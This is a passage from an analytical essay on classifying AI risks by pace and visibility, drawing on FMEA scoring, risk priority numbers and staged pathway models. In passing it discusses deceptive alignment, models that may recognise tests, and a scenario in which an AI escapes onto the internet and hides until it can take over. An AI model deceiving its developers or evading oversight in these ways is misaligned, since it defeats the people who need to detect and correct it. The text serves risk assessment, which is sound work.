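Recording pace and visibility as attributes gives each case one entry, including the overt attack, which the two categories leave out. It also lets people attach remedies to each attribute, as *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* does with its own seven dimensions. The paper argues that fixed categories cannot capture the many causes of AI risks, and notes that psychiatrists combined categories with dimensions for similar reasons. If remedies were attached to pace and visibility, people could look up the usual ones for slow harms and for hidden harms, even when facing a new risk.

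Crossing two attributes in a grid can also reveal gaps in a list of risks. Turchin and Denkenberger report that their grid helped them identify risks that people typically overlook. If a company's register listed thirty slow, visible risks and no fast, hidden ones, its managers could ask whether the company had none or nobody had looked for them.

Recording pace and visibility as separate attributes also preserves information that a merged category loses. Merging them would do little harm if nearly all slow failures were hidden and nearly all hidden failures were slow, but nobody can check this using a register that has already merged them. Officials who recorded the two separately could measure the overlap and merge them later if the overlap turned out to be almost complete.

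Treating pace and visibility as attributes takes more work and produces a less memorable result. The AI Risk Repository contains 1,725 risks. If two people each rated the pace and visibility of every risk, they would make 6,900 judgements, which would take 575 hours at five minutes each. They would also disagree more often. If they gave the same answer 80% of the time for each attribute, and the two attributes were independent, they would agree on both only 64% of the time. Officials would also have to explain a table of ratings to ministers and journalists, who would find a phrase like "creeping crisis" much easier to remember.

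Attributes also fail to separate the late discovery from the dormant flaw. Both are fast and hidden, but searching access logs would not reveal the flaw, because no system has yet misbehaved. Raters might not even agree that the flaw is fast, because the systems fail within a day but companies took three years to become dependent on them.

### How engineers score detection

Engineers already record how hard failures are to detect. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they list the ways a product could fail, along with the causes and effects of each failure. As Ciani, Guidi and Patrizi (2019) explain in *A Critical Comparison of Alternative Risk Priority Numbers*, they usually score severity ($S$), occurrence ($O$) and detection ($D$) from 1 to 10. The detection scale runs the opposite way from what its name suggests, with 10 for failures that are hardest to detect. Multiplying the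 scores gives a risk priority number,

$$\text{RPN} = S \times O \times D,$$

and engineers traditionally deal with the highest numbers first.

Suppose an overt attack would be extremely severe, unlikely, and easy to detect. Its number is $10 \times 2 \times 2 = 40$. A hidden attack that was equally severe and unlikely might get $10 \times 2 \times 9 = 180$. The higher number makes sense because people would be less likely to stop the hidden attack before it did its damage.

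A fault that makes an airline's chatbot misquote some fares is also unlikely, but it does only moderate harm, and staff have a middling chance of catching it. Its number is $4 \times 2 \times 5 = 40$, the same as for the overt attack. An engineer who looked only at this number would treat wrong fares and an attack on a country's ports as equally urgent.

Such ties are common. *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers* (Wheeler, 2011) points out that the 1,000 possible combinations of scores produce only 120 different products, with up to 24 combinations sharing the same product. In a manufacturing example from Quality Digest (2020), a defect that could kill a customer but that inspectors would nearly always catch scores $10 \times 8 \times 3 = 240$, the same as a minor annoyance that they would rarely catch ($3 \times 8 \times 10$).

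Wheeler's deeper objection is that the scores are only rankings. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad, so multiplying the scores has no clear meaning. Adding them is reasonable if each step on a scale multiplies the risk by the same factor, such as ten. The sums for the overt attack, the hidden attack and the wrong fares are 14, 21 and 11, which puts them in a sensible order. But Ciani and colleagues found that adding produces even more ties, with up to 75 combinations sharing one sum.

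Wheeler suggests keeping the scores separate by rating each property from 1 to 5 and writing the ratings side by side, in the order severity, occurrence, detection. Roughly converted to this scale, the hidden attack becomes 515, the overt attack 511 and the wrong fares 213. No two combinations share a code, and a mild failure can never outrank a severe one. The drawback is that even a small difference in severity outweighs any difference in the other two ratings. A failure rated 455, which is nearly certain to happen and nearly impossible to detect, would rank below one rated 511, which is very unlikely and easy to detect.

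The car industry has since stopped multiplying the scores. In 2019 the American industry group AIAG and its German counterpart published a joint handbook that replaced the product with tables of "action priority" (AIAG, 2019). According to Quality Digest, the new method gives the most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. Engineers still score detection, so the change is a reason against multiplying attributes but not against recording them.

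A severity-first method is less helpful for existential risks. If every risk could end in human extinction, they would all get the top severity score, and their order would depend next on likelihood, for which nobody has reliable estimates. Sienicki and Sienicki call their work a failure-mode analysis but decline to assign scores for occurrence or detectability. A government could still use the detection ratings without ranking the risks, by checking whether anyone was watching for each one.

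FMEA is also a poor fit for some creeping failures, because it starts from something that goes wrong. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) adapts FMEA to AI and extends it to failures that arise between components. In one example, an assistant retrieves an outdated repair procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The paper also includes governance failures, such as bad incentives. But an engineer might find nothing to enter for the job losses, since the AI does exactly what employers want. The three scores also leave out pace, so FMEA is a precedent only for recording visibility.

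### Hidden from whom?

One might object that visibility is a property of the observer, not the failure. A security specialist who read the company's access logs would see the theft at once, while its directors would not know that anything had happened. Labeling the theft "hidden" would then describe the directors' knowledge more than the theft itself.

The objection is correct, and it can be met by recording who could notice a failure, how, and how soon. In the late discovery, the security team could notice within a day if someone had the job of reading the logs. Customers would notice five months later, when criminals used their details. The entry would then change from "hidden" to "detectable within a day, though nobody is looking", which suggests assigning someone to read the logs.

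Engineers already treat detection partly in this way, scoring the chance that existing checks will find a failure rather than how obvious the failure is in itself. The example scale in Accendo Reliability (2018) for products already in use depends largely on the means of detection.

| Score | How people would detect the failure |
|---|---|
| 4 or 5 | Planned tests or monitoring while the product is running |
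| 6 or 7 | Planned tests or monitoring while it is out of operation |
| 8 or 9 | Unplanned tests or inspections while it is out of operation |
| 10 | No way to detect it in use |

The higher score in each pair means detection is possible but not likely. Detection also involves timing, because Ciani and colleagues define it as diagnosing a failure before its effects appear.

A score alone can still hide why a failure goes undetected. On a scale reproduced by Chris Johnson in *FMECA*, a failure gets a 10 if the existing check cannot detect it, and also if there is no check. A company that keeps access logs but never reads them could start reading them right away, while one whose tests cannot find a dormant flaw may have to wait for researchers to invent better tests. Recording the means of detection distinguishes these two cases.

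Treating visibility as an attribute also guards against assuming that a failure is undetectable by definition. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies an extended form of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to deceptive alignment, in which an AI system only appears to have the goals its developers intended. It rates the chance of detection as extremely low because the deception is, by definition, not obvious. But someone who can read the model's reasoning or inspect its internal workings might fairly easily find a failure that is not obvious to a casual user. Whether they would find it depends on how good those methods are, which can't be determined from the definition.

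Specifying who could detect a failure and how should also help raters agree. *Objective Detection Ranking Guidelines for Performing Process Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (1999) describes the car industry's detection criteria as very subjective and hard to apply. Mississippi State University's *PFMEA Severity Occurence Detection Criteria* advise a team to average two scores if the difference is small, so that a 2 and a 6 become a 4, and to discuss larger differences until everyone accepts the result. Another team using this method might arrive at a different score. Raters can check whether a company keeps access logs and how often anyone reads them, which gives them firmer grounds for agreement than debating whether detection deserves a 4.

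The narrowed judgement is harder to record, because checking the chatbot's replies would not reveal it. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* describes visibility in terms of which consequences a safety assessment can detect. The entry might list researchers as the observers, a long-term study as the means, and two years as the time. If nobody is running such a study, the entry should include that too.

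These entries also need dates. Pan and colleagues warn that evidence about an AI system's reliability may no longer hold after a change to the model, its instructions or its tools. The same applies to evidence that people would notice a failure, particularly if a newer model is better at recognising tests.

### A pathway with several stages

Even a careful entry can be misleading if pace and visibility change as the failure develops. The dormant flaw needs at least four entries.

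| Stage | Pace | Who could notice, and how | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training leaves a flaw in the model | Weeks | The developer, by testing it in unusual conditions | Test more widely before release |
| Hundreds of companies adopt the model | Three years | A regulator, by asking which models companies use | Keep some independent systems |
| Rare conditions make the systems fail | Hours | Everyone, because services stop | Switch to backups |
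| Companies try to work without the model | Months | Managers, by timing the recovery | Train staff to work without it |

The pathway solves the problem with using pace and visibility as attributes, because raters no longer have to choose between "slow" and "fast". It separates the flaw from its late discovery, since each offers different chances to intervene. It also shows that people notice the flaw only at the third stage, when it is too late to reduce the companies' dependence on the model.

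The other cases also look different when divided into stages. Official statistics may show office jobs disappearing while nobody records that the remaining staff can no longer check the AI's work. An overt attack may follow a long period of concealment. Turchin and Denkenberger include a stage at which an AI system has escaped onto the internet but stays hidden because it cannot yet take over. Someone who classified the attack as fast and visible might prepare only for the final stage.

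Sienicki and Sienicki similarly want separate evidence for each step. They point out that blocking one essential step reduces the risk from that pathway, although the harm may still occur through another.

Pathways are harder to agree on than attributes because two analysts may divide the same risk into different stages. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that some steps may happen together and that a failure may start partway along the sequence. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* notes that each of its pathways represents only one scenario for a risk. It describes every pathway as a hazard, an event and a consequence, which works well for an attack. But it finds no single event that triggers environmental damage from data centres, and many creeping failures would pose the same problem.

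Rating each stage separately also multiplies the work. If each of the repository's 1,725 risks had four stages, two people rating the pace and visibility of every stage would have to make 27,600 judgements between them. At five minutes each, those judgements would take 2,300 hours in total, not counting the time needed to work out the pathways.

### Choosing between them

For a long list of risks, treating pace and visibility as two separate attributes is the best compromise. It includes every case exactly once and separates most of the cases that need different remedies. A few broad levels for each attribute would probably be enough. Ciani and colleagues report that many engineers recommend five or fewer, because people often cannot distinguish ten. The levels for pace could be hours, months, years and decades, measured from the first harm to the point of no return. A flaw that lay dormant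 during three years of growing dependence would then not be rated slow because of those years. For visibility, each entry should specify an observer, a means of detection and a time.

Describing pathways is worth the extra work for the few risks that could be catastrophic, especially those that build up slowly and end suddenly. The categories are still useful as names. A newspaper can call job losses a creeping failure without implying that they are hidden, as long as the risk register it draws on records both pace and visibility.

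Researchers could test this advice by giving several pairs of officials the same fifty risks, asking each pair to use one of the four options, and comparing how often the partners agreed. They could then ask each official to choose remedies, and have specialists judge the choices without knowing which option the official had used. If officials with the merged category chose remedies as well as the others did, the extra detail would not be worth the effort.
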